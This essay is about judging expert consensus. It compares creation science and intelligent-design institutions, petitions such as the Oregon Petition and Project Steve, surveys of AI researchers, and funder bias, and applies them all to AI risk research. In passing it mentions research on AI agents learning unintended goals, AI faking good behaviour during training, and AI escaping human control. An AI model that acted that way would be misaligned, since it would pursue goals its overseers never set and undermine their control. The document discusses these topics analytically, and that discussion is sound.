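Overton also objected that creationists treated any evidence against evolution as evidence for creation, as if there were only two possibilities. One of the state's own witnesses, Chandra Wickramasinghe, proposed a third, that comets had brought life to Earth. Wickramasinghe also said that "no rational scientist" would explain the planet's geology by a worldwide flood. Overton thought people could approach an inquiry however they liked, but could not call it scientific if they "start with a conclusion and refuse to change it". He gave the Creation Research Society's membership rule as an example.

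Louisiana passed a similar law the same year. The original bill defined creation science with a list that included a worldwide flood and a recent origin of the Earth. A Senate committee removed the list on 28 May 1981, the day after opponents of the Arkansas law went to court. The legislator who proposed the change said it was not meant to defeat the bill's purpose.

The Supreme Court struck down the Louisiana law in *Edwards v. Aguillard* in 1987. Brennan (1987) wrote for the majority that the law's primary purpose was to promote a religious doctrine. The state claimed the law protected academic freedom, but teachers were already free to present any scientific theory, and the law only restricted them. The majority did not need to define science to reach this result. It also left states free to teach "a variety of scientific theories" about human origins if the aim was to improve science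 teaching.

### Intelligent design and the mainstream journal

When the Supreme Court ruled in 1987, a creationist textbook called *Of Pandas and People* was already in draft. In 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, adopted a statement for biology teachers to read to ninth-grade students, which referred them to the published book as a source on intelligent design. Parents sued, and in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005) Judge John E. Jones compared drafts of the book from before and after the ruling. The early drafts defined creation as the abrupt beginning of various forms of life "through an intelligent agency", with fish already having fins and birds already having feathers. The later drafts defined intelligent design the same way. Shortly after the ruling, the writers had replaced about 150 uses of "creation" and related words with "intelligent design".

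Intelligent design also had an institute, the Discovery Institute, which employed people with doctorates and collected scientists' signatures for *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism*. It did not require belief in a young Earth, and leading figures urged creationists to join and postpone their disputes about the Earth's age. But its internal plan, the Wedge Document, set the goal of replacing materialistic explanations with the understanding that God created nature and human beings. An independent research institute can also have a mission, but its staff should be able to report that the evidence points the other way. The Discovery Institute's planners had settled on the answer before the research, and an outsider would have needed the document to know this.

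In August 2004 the movement gained a marker of science that creation science had lacked, an article in a peer-reviewed biology journal. The *Proceedings of the Biological Society of Washington*, which mostly published descriptions of new species, ran an article in favour of intelligent design by Stephen Meyer, who directed the institute's programme on the subject. The article reviewed existing literature and reported no new research.

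The following month the society's council repudiated the paper. It said that the editor, Richard Sternberg, had handled the whole process himself without involving an associate editor, as was usual, and that the subject was unsuitable for the journal. Sternberg, a biologist with two doctorates, answered that he was the best qualified of the editors and had chosen himself to handle the paper. He said that three biologists with university posts had reviewed it and found it worth publishing, though they did not necessarily agree with its argument. He has refused to name them, out of concern for their careers. Sternberg and Meyer had both spoken at a conference on intelligent design. Sternberg had also joined the editorial board of a creationist study group, though he said he was sceptical of its young-Earth beliefs.

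Sternberg later complained of religious discrimination. A federal office that looked into the complaint took his side on the peer review and found that some managers at the Smithsonian Institution had tried to force him out. The office did not go beyond an initial investigation, so outsiders still cannot tell how thorough the peer review was. The journal could have had an editor without ties to the author's cause choose the referees. The council disowned the paper within weeks, which shows how a journal can correct itself.

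Mainstream peer review can fail even without a sympathetic editor. Oreskes (2019), in *Systematicity is necessary but not sufficient*, describes how the journal *Proteomics* accepted a paper on mitochondria that credited a "mighty creator". Bloggers noticed this after the paper appeared online, and the journal withdrew it because much of it was plagiarised. One paper in a good journal is therefore weak evidence, whichever side produces it, and an outsider learns more from a long series of papers that other researchers use and test.

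Jones found no such series for intelligent design. Michael Behe, a biochemist and the defence's main expert, argued that some biological systems could not have evolved in steps because they would stop working if they lost any part. He conceded that no peer-reviewed article supported design with experiments or calculations that explained in detail how the design happened. When lawyers showed him 58 peer-reviewed publications, nine books and several textbook chapters on how the immune system evolved, he replied that these were not "good enough". He and another defence witness had proposed an experiment to grow a bacterium's whip-like tail in the laboratory, but nobody, including them, had tried it. Jones ruled that intelligent design was not science but expressed no opinion on whether it was true.

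### Whether creation science was testable

The philosopher Larry Laudan welcomed the result in Arkansas but disagreed with Judge Overton's reasoning. In *Science at the Bar* (1982), he pointed out that creationists make many testable claims, such as that the Earth is young and that a flood explains its geology, and that scientists had tested these claims and found them false. He argued that calling them untestable protected them from the evidence that refuted them. He thought Overton had confused a theory with its supporters, since people can hold a testable belief stubbornly. He also rejected the requirement that science explain things by natural law, because Newton had good evidence for gravity long before anyone could explain it.

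Ruse replied in *Pro Judice* (1982) that the American constitution forbids schools to promote religion but not to teach bad science, so proving creation science false would not have won the case. He also maintained that supernatural creation lies outside science. The creationists' own books gave him some support. Duane Gish, a leader of the Institute for Creation Research, had written that the Creator used "processes which are not now operating anywhere in the natural universe", and that scientific investigation could reveal nothing about them.

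Ruse was probably right about the law and about miracles. But Laudan's distinction is more useful to someone deciding what to believe, because it separates the worth of a claim from the conduct of the people who make it. Edis (2018) makes a similar distinction in *From creationism to economics*. He considers creationist ideas a failed explanation, and failure is normal in science. He thinks "pseudoscience" fits institutions better than ideas, and uses it for institutions that protect a conviction from criticism instead of helping people learn.

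Oreskes calls creationism, homeopathy and climate change denial "facsimile sciences", a term close in meaning to "science mimicry". She is responding to the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene, who held that science differs from other kinds of knowledge in being more systematic. But creationists, who classify their research areas and use scored referee reports, can also be very systematic. Oreskes says the motives behind a facsimile are not necessarily malicious.

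For an outsider, the most useful sign in this history is a conclusion fixed in advance. It appears in the society's statement of belief, the institute's unchangeable statement of faith, the question about a young-Earth framework and the Wedge Document. Such a conclusion may still be true, but the group would have kept announcing it even if it were false, so the announcement gives almost no information about whether it is true. Outsiders can check for this without knowing any biology by asking whether members who change their minds may stay and whether the group's journal would print a result against its central claim.

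### The same questions for AI risk research

People who study catastrophic risks from AI have also built their own institutions. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to overlapping communities interested in existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. It examines the field's web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argues that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. The field has since grown well beyond those communities, so this account is partly out of date. But researchers still publish a good deal on forums such as LessWrong, where readers vote and comment on posts but peer review is not required.

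Unlike the creationist journals, these forums have no required creed. Alexander Turner was the lead author of a 2021 paper proving that, in certain mathematical settings, the best strategy for most goals involves gaining power or keeping options open. Others cited it as support for fears about AI. In 2024 Turner, by then working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* on the field's own forum. He argued that theorems like his reveal little about the systems that companies actually train.

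Prizes have also gone to dissenting work. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, ran an essay contest on the subject. One first prize went to an essay attacking a well-known argument for a sudden loss of control. A second prize went to an essay that gave a less than 1 percent chance that AI systems will by default learn to fake good behaviour during training. The Institute for Creation Research would probably not give a prize to an essay arguing that the Earth is very old.

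A group can also commit itself to a conclusion without requiring an oath. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, originally meant to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. Its charter did not stop it from reversing its position when he came to think this was dangerous. But it now campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and an employee who came to think the danger was small would have little reason to stay. Agreement among its current staff is therefore weak evidence, for much the same reason as agreement among members of the Creation Research Society. However, researchers who leave the institute can keep working in the same field and publishing in the same places.

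AI risk research also appears regularly in mainstream venues. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported on an AI agent that learned a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, so it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. Referees with no stake in claims of catastrophe can check a result like this, and other laboratories can repeat it. The result shows that training can instil the wrong goal, but not that the mistake will one day kill people. As with Gentry's haloes, a published finding supports only what it shows, although AI risk research has many more such findings and they bear more directly on its main claim.

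Governments have set up bodies to test AI systems too, starting in 2023 with Britain's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Creation science never had an equivalent, except arguably Wilson's committee. The testers can find that a system is less capable or better behaved than the warnings suggested. They aren't wholly separate from the field, since they have recruited some of its prominent researchers. Their tests also measure only what present systems do, so a long-range forecast of catastrophe needs further argument.

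None of this shows that the warnings are correct, because a field can have reasonably sound institutions and a mistaken central idea. Edis discusses parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers, whose researchers run controlled experiments, publish in professional journals and have had a group at Edinburgh University since 1985. He still thinks they have probably found nothing.

Those who dismiss the risk have institutions of their own. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, says its mission is to promote policies that accelerate innovation. In January 2016 it gave its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for opponents of technology, to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, and later that year it published a report that treated such fears as myths. Its staff do not sign a creed that AI is safe, but the think tank would find it awkward to conclude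 that innovation in AI should slow down. Its reassurance therefore deserves the same skepticism as a warning from a group that campaigns for a halt. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) looks more like a statement of faith, though nobody has to sign it to work in the industry. It consists largely of sentences that begin "We believe", and it lists existential risk among the ideas of the enemy.

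Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are in a stronger position because they work at a university, publish in peer-reviewed journals and have no charter to defend. But they made their main case against the catastrophe forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a long essay published by an institute at Columbia University, and they continue it in their own newsletter. Their peer-reviewed papers, like those on the other side, mostly establish narrower points than the forecast readers want to judge.

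## Petitions signed by experts

When published research cannot settle a forecast, its supporters often collect signatures. A petition or open letter gives readers a text, a number and usually some impressive job titles. An outsider may take these for the agreement among experts that Goldman thought worth looking for. But the number depends on more than how many people agree:

signatures = people eligible to sign × share who agree × share of those who hear of the petition and sign

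A petition's signature count doesn't measure how many eligible people agree with it. Suppose that 10 million people are eligible and 30,000 sign. That could happen if 100,000 people (1 percent) agree with the text and 30 percent of them sign, or if 9 million (90 percent) agree and 1 in 300 of them signs. Organisers rarely know how many people read the text and decided against signing, and people who disagree have nowhere to record it. If the signatures are genuine and the signers meant what they signed, at least 0.3 percent of the eligible people in this example agree.

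### The Oregon Petition

These figures are close to those of a real petition. In 1998 Arthur Robinson, who ran the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small research group, began circulating a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. He circulated it again in 2007. Signers urged the US government to reject the treaty and agreed that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that these gases would cause catastrophic heating in the foreseeable future. The petition had 31,487 signatures by October 2016, according to the Snopes fact-check *30000 scientists reject climate change*. Of the signers, 9,029 had doctorates and 12,715 had only a bachelor's degree or its equivalent.

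Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against climate science, points out that the organisers accepted anyone with at least a bachelor's degree in a field they considered appropriate. More than 10 million Americans have earned science degrees since 1971. By Robinson's own count, 10,102 signers were in engineering and general science, 3,046 in medicine and 39 in climatology. A doctorate in metallurgy gives someone little expertise in climate, just as Browning's doctorate in zoology gave him little expertise in earthquakes.

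Robinson sent out the petition with a manuscript that looked almost exactly like an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the academy who had also advised a tobacco company, wrote the cover letter. The academy's council announced that it had nothing to do with the petition and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the manuscript. Robinson told the journal *Science* that he had copied the format because scientists like to read it, not to fool anyone. He sent the same manuscript to everyone he asked to sign, so their opinions were not independent, and an error in it could have misled many of them at once.

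Pranksters added Charles Darwin, *Star Wars* characters and the pop singer Geri Halliwell to the list, giving Halliwell a degree in microbiology. Robinson said there was no way to filter out fakes when thousands of signatures were arriving. A few fake names hardly change a total of 31,000, but they showed how little checking he had done.

In 2001 the magazine *Scientific American* did some checking of its own. It took a random sample of 30 from the 1,400 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and could identify 26 of them:

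- Eleven stood by their signatures. Of these, one was doing climate research at the time, two more knew a relevant field, and the other eight had judged the matter only informally.
- Six would no longer sign.
- Three did not remember the petition.
- Five did not reply, and one had died.

From this, the magazine estimated that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition, a small fraction of the field. It called the estimate crude, and because the sample included only three such people, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 420. Still, outsiders could learn more about expert support from a few dozen enquiries than from the 31,000 names.

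### A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism

The Discovery Institute started its list, *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism*, in 2001 with about 100 names. It had about 700 by 2007 and more than 1,000 by 2019. Signers say they are sceptical that random mutation and natural selection can "account for the complexity of life" and encourage careful examination of the evidence. A biologist with no doubts about evolution could agree, because evolution also involves other processes, such as chance changes in how common a gene is. Several signers told the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, that they accepted that living things share common ancestors. Yet Stephen Meyer presented the list to Ohio's Board of Education in 2002 as proof of a genuine controversy over Darwin's theory.

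Only about a quarter of the signers in 2007 were biologists. The Discovery Institute also tended to give each signer's most prestigious affiliation instead of the current one. It listed Jonathan Wells under the University of California, Berkeley, where he had earned his doctorate, although he worked for the institute.

The National Center for Science Education answered in 2003 with Project Steve, a parody petition that only scientists named Steven, Stephanie or something similar may sign. Its statement is much harder to misread. Signers agree that the evidence overwhelmingly favours common ancestry and that schools should not teach intelligent design as science. The organisers hoped for 100 signatures and got them in about ten days. By August 2026 there were 1,514 signers, more than half of them biologists.

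Project Steve also allows a rough comparison of support for the two sides. About 1 percent of scientists are named Steve or a variant of it, and the name is unrelated to their views on evolution. In July 2007 the Discovery Institute's list contained eight Steves, while Project Steve had passed 800 that April. Among the Steves who signed, supporters of evolution therefore outnumbered the Discovery Institute's signers by about 100 to 1. Signers still chose whether to sign, so the ratio would change if one side recruited harder than the other.

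In 2005 the archaeologist R. Joe Brandon answered the Discovery Institute's petition with one of his own. In four days, by email and word of mouth, he collected 7,733 signatures from scientists who opposed the teaching of intelligent design, about 68 percent of whom worked in fields related to biology. The Discovery Institute had taken four years to collect 400. Brandon and a colleague checked that signers' internet addresses matched the institutions they named. Speed is also an imperfect measure of support, since it depends on who forwards the email to whom. A 2009 Pew Research Center poll is a better measure because its respondents had not volunteered for a cause. Of the scientists polled, 97 percent said that humans and other living things have evolved.

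### Statements about AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Early versions of the list included President Xi Jinping of China and Yann LeCun, who had not signed and disagreed with the letter. Unlike Robinson, the institute stopped displaying new names until its staff could check them.

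The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation, so people could sign it for different reasons. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred signers to ask why they had signed. Relatively few of those who replied saw AI as a looming threat to humanity, although newspapers had treated the letter as a warning of doom. Many worried more about how fast companies were competing, and many did not expect a pause to happen.

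The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months later, is a single sentence. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The sentence contains no probability, date or remedy, so people who put the chance of extinction anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 90 percent can sign it. Bengio had supported the pause and Sam Altman of OpenAI had not, but both could accept this text.

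The organisers wanted a short text because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They hoped experts who took these risks seriously would learn that others did too. A broad sentence suits that purpose, but supporters sometimes cite the signatures as proof of more than shared concern. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, claims that the field has a broad consensus about the threat and cites as support the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed. Hundreds of signers cannot establish a consensus among many thousands of researchers. The proposal also cites a survey in which 38 percent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. The survey is better evidence that concern is widespread, but 38 percent is not a consensus.

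People who reject the warnings have collected names too. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. BCS had about 70,000 members, so even if every signer had been a member, they would have made up only about 2 percent. The other members may have agreed, disagreed or never seen the letter.

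In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much more specific statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The heads of the three companies who had signed the 2023 sentence were not among the prominent supporters, which suggests that much of the earlier agreement depended on the wording. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Prince Harry's and Bannon's signatures help show that people of different politics and social backgrounds share the worry, but they are not evidence about how a superintelligent system would behave.

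In November 2026, an even stranger coalition signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The statement went online the day before the company's shares began trading. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers included safety researchers, AI ethicists, advocates of open-source software and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement.

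Agreement between opponents can be stronger evidence than agreement between allies, because opponents are less likely to share a bias or copy each other. But this holds only if they agree on the same point. A safety researcher might sign because of the race and an accelerationist because of the lobbying. Signers also affirm only that Anthropic warns about AI escaping control, which they can do without believing the warning. The list is therefore not evidence that AI experts expect a catastrophe.

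The site's early list of about 90 people included roughly a dozen mathematicians, two novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, doesn't give someone special insight into a company's lobbying. Some signers knew the industry well, but a few of them, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, had built AI companies themselves. Outsiders can check parts of the accusation without relying on the signers. For example, the organisers say Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, and anyone can compare the old and new versions of the policy.

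Knowing who organised a petition also helps in judging it. The Center for AI Safety's press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the centre as joining "a rare coalition". Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the centre's newsletter that the centre had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatures (*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, 2026).

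The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) draws on a more clearly defined group, because all 1,171 signers are employees of leading AI companies. However, the organisers do not give the number of employees they reached, so the share who signed is unknown. In a copy of the list from 28 July, 533 of the 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Because nearly half worked at Anthropic, the total reflects opinion there more than at Google, a far larger company. In the same copy, 267 signers were anonymous. The signers do know the technology, and many of them could lose money if development slowed, which makes their concern harder to dismiss.

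The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. They wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time". The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, presents this request for an option as a call for an actual slowdown. Some signers do want one. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that countries and companies must coordinate to slow the race. Laura Weidinger of Google was more cautious, saying that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. A reader who sees only the headline would think all 1,171 employees share Gao's opinion.

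### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey starts with a list of people, so the researchers know how many of them did not answer. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and received 2,778 replies. Katja Grace, who led the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they contacted about 20,000 people and that 15 percent took part. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

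A response rate of 15 percent still leaves a lot of room for error. Even using the lower figure of 38 percent, the true share could be anywhere from about 6 percent (0.15 × 38), if everyone who did not reply would have given less than a 10 percent chance, to about 91 percent, if they would all have given 10 percent or more. The researchers need evidence about the people who did not reply to narrow this range.

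Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University answered nearly the same question. Their median answer before the event was about 50 percent, compared with the researchers' 5 percent. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the audience was a different kind of group and answered more than two years later.

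Grace has several reasons to think worried researchers did not distort her results this way. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The team paid participants, which should attract people without strong feelings about the subject. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left in protest at the extinction questions. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. These checks make a large distortion unlikely, but Grace was defending her own survey and acknowledges that her group has ties to the AI safety community.

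Some researchers did refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Three years later he signed the statement against Anthropic, so signing it did not necessarily mean that a person expected doom. Grace roughly guesses, from a tiny informal poll, that such objections might explain at most 10 percent of refusals.

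O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They emailed 99,516 researchers who had published on AI and analysed 4,260 responses, a response rate of about 4 percent. (Their own figure of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey.) They think asking researchers for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, so they asked an open question about the one thing that worried respondents most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation.

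RAI UK's summary of this work is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. That conclusion goes too far, as RAI UK partly concedes in the summary. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may still worry most about misinformation, and another 4 percent of answers were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. The two surveys are compatible if many researchers see a small but real chance of disaster and few consider it their main worry. In the later survey, 87 percent also thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

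Survey results depend heavily on who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. (P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe.) Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, defining an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. In the recruitment channels where the researchers could track invitations, 20 percent of the people they invited completed the survey. That rate is higher than in either of the larger surveys, but the sample may still overrepresent people who worry about AI, because someone who thinks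 the harms are minor is less likely to have made a career of studying them.

Surveys are also slow, and researchers' views can change quickly. In 2022, researchers saw an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In 2023, they saw an even chance of this by 2047. Neither large survey can show what researchers think after the advances of 2025 and 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* is less representative than either survey but much more recent.

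### When a list of names is enough

Petitions are most useful for rebutting the claim that no serious person holds a view. AI Impacts makes this argument for its survey, saying that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax, and that the answers showed this was false. A list of names can show the same thing without measuring what share of experts agree, provided that the signers are real, know the subject and endorsed the view in question. The one-sentence statement on extinction from 2023 met these conditions. It named the risk explicitly, and Hinton and Bengio later explained their fears at length in their own words.

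William Dembski of the Discovery Institute defended *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism* by saying that nobody had ever doubted that most scientists accept evolution, and that the interesting question was whether any serious ones reject it. A petition is a reasonable way to answer that question, but this one was a poor test because people who accept common ancestry could sign it. A view can also have some qualified supporters and still be fringe. By one estimate, about 105 American biologists had signed by 2007, or roughly 0.01 percent of the country's biological scientists.

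A petition can show that a view is common if most of a known group signs it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, over 90 percent, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned. So few people were missing that their views hardly mattered to the result. Even so, employees may have signed because their colleagues were watching or because they owned shares that a collapse would have made worthless. The organisers of the statements on AI risk have not published what share of any group of experts signed.

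## Expert voices paid from the same source

Agreement among experts, whether they sign one list or write separate reports, is strong evidence only if they could have made different mistakes. Twenty doctors who each examined a patient are more convincing than twenty who read the same colleague's notes. Researchers who all depend on one funder may also make the same mistakes, even if nobody paid them to reach a particular conclusion.

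Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much such a group can tell a listener. They treated each source as an estimate with some error, and allowed the errors to be correlated. A group of dependent sources then carries only as much information as a smaller group of independent ones. The size of that smaller group is the effective number of voices. If all the sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the formula is:

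n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources. When r is 0, one source's error doesn't help predict another's. When r is 1, all the sources make the same error, as in Goldman's example of a disciple who believes whatever his leader believes.

The formula comes from how errors cancel in an average. If each source's error has variance σ² (its average squared size), the average of n independent sources has an error variance of σ²/n. Correlated errors cancel less, so the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number of voices is the number of independent sources whose average would have that larger variance.

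| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 voices | 20 voices | 100 voices | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, twenty voices are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 2. Suppose that forecasters of some AI milestone are typically wrong by 10 years. The average of twenty independent forecasts would typically be wrong by about 2 years. With a correlation of 0.5, it would typically be wrong by about 7 years, and adding a thousand more forecasters would hardly reduce the error.

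One equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's would raise the effective number from 1.9 to 2.9, but only if the listener gives that outsider about a third of the total weight. A simple average of all 21 forecasts would give the outsider less than 5 percent of the weight and lose most of the benefit.

The correlation that matters is between experts' errors, not their opinions. Astronomers agree almost perfectly about the date of the next eclipse because they are right, so their agreement is no sign of a shared mistake. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can calculate how strongly forecasters' errors were correlated. Nobody can do this yet for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, so an outsider has to look for things that could lead experts into the same error, such as shared training, reading or sources of income.

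### How funders can bias a field without bribery

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks began with an irregular beat, so cardiologists hoped that suppressing irregular beats would prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test the drugs. A cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard measured deaths, which took years. Two enthusiasts, Joel Morganroth and Winkle, measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

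Drug companies preferred to work with the enthusiasts. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, and researchers with other views attended but did not present. When Winkle noticed possible deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept getting favourable results published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels. Soon even scientists without industry money were using the quick measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

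Morganroth had held the same views before he worked with industry, and Holman and Bruner stress that he was not a hack. The companies didn't need to change anyone's mind, because they could choose which researchers to support.

To check that unconscious bias was not the cause, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 perfectly honest researchers. In each round, they choose between a drug that succeeds 45 percent of the time and no treatment, which succeeds 50 percent of the time. Their methods differ, so some see higher or lower success rates than these. Industry pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug appear to succeed more than 48 percent of the time. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there, most often someone who runs many trials.

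The effect builds up as newcomers join. If 19 researchers each run 75 trials a round, a newcomer has about a 5 percent chance of learning from any one of them. If one researcher runs an extra 100 trials, the chance that a newcomer learns from that researcher rises to about 11 percent. In the simulations, even small amounts of funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option. Funding did not have this effect when everyone began with the same method, because industry then had nobody to select.

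Independent funding does not necessarily solve the problem. If a public agency rewards the most productive researchers and counts industry-funded trials toward their productivity, it gives more money to the people industry chose. Holman and Bruner found that this makes the bias worse.

Funders can also choose which results people hear about. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models what the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call the tobacco strategy. An industry promotes independent studies that happen to favour it, and pays for new studies but publishes only the favourable ones. Both methods can be very effective even against policymakers who reason correctly from all the evidence that reaches them. In the model, journalists who try to report both sides fairly can accidentally mislead the public in the same way.

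Genuine studies can badly mislead someone who sees only a selection of them. Suppose 50 teams test a harmful product, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly finding it harmless. If the product really were harmless, each would have an 80 percent chance of finding so. About ten of the 50 studies will be reassuring, and each reassuring result is four times as likely if the product is harmless as if it is harmful. A legislator who receives only those ten, and takes them for a fair sample, will think they shift the odds in favour of safety by a factor of 4¹⁰, or more than a million, even though all 50 studies together are overwhelming evidence of harm.

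### The tobacco industry's research council

The best-documented precedent began in January 1954, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. American cigarette companies announced in newspapers across the country that they were setting up a body to fund research into tobacco and health. It later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Its scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, already believed that heredity played a large part in cancer.

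A board of outside scientists awarded the council's grants, many of them to respected universities. Much of the research was sound, but little of it tested whether cigarettes cause disease. Industry lawyers also picked some "special projects" without the board's review. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, ruled that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades and that the council had taken part.

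Most of the grantees did not share the industry's official doubts. In a 1989 survey, more than 90 percent of those who replied agreed that smoking causes serious and often fatal diseases. To find the bias, an outsider would therefore have had to look at which questions the council paid them to study and how the companies used the fact that research was still going on, rather than ask the grantees what they believed.

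### Money behind the warnings about AI

Much of the money for work on catastrophic AI risk comes from a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it ran the essay contest that rewarded dissenting work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. According to Fortune (2025), she traces much of their money to a small group of donors in the effective altruism movement, including Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. She estimates that these donors have put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, has cited her research to argue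 that public distrust of AI is manufactured.

Estimates of the total vary widely. According to a report by the Bull Moose Project, a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. But by the report's own count, only about $611 million of the money spent, roughly a tenth, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. Much of the rest presumably went to unrelated causes, since Coefficient Giving is also a major funder of global health. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's coverage of the report deceptive.

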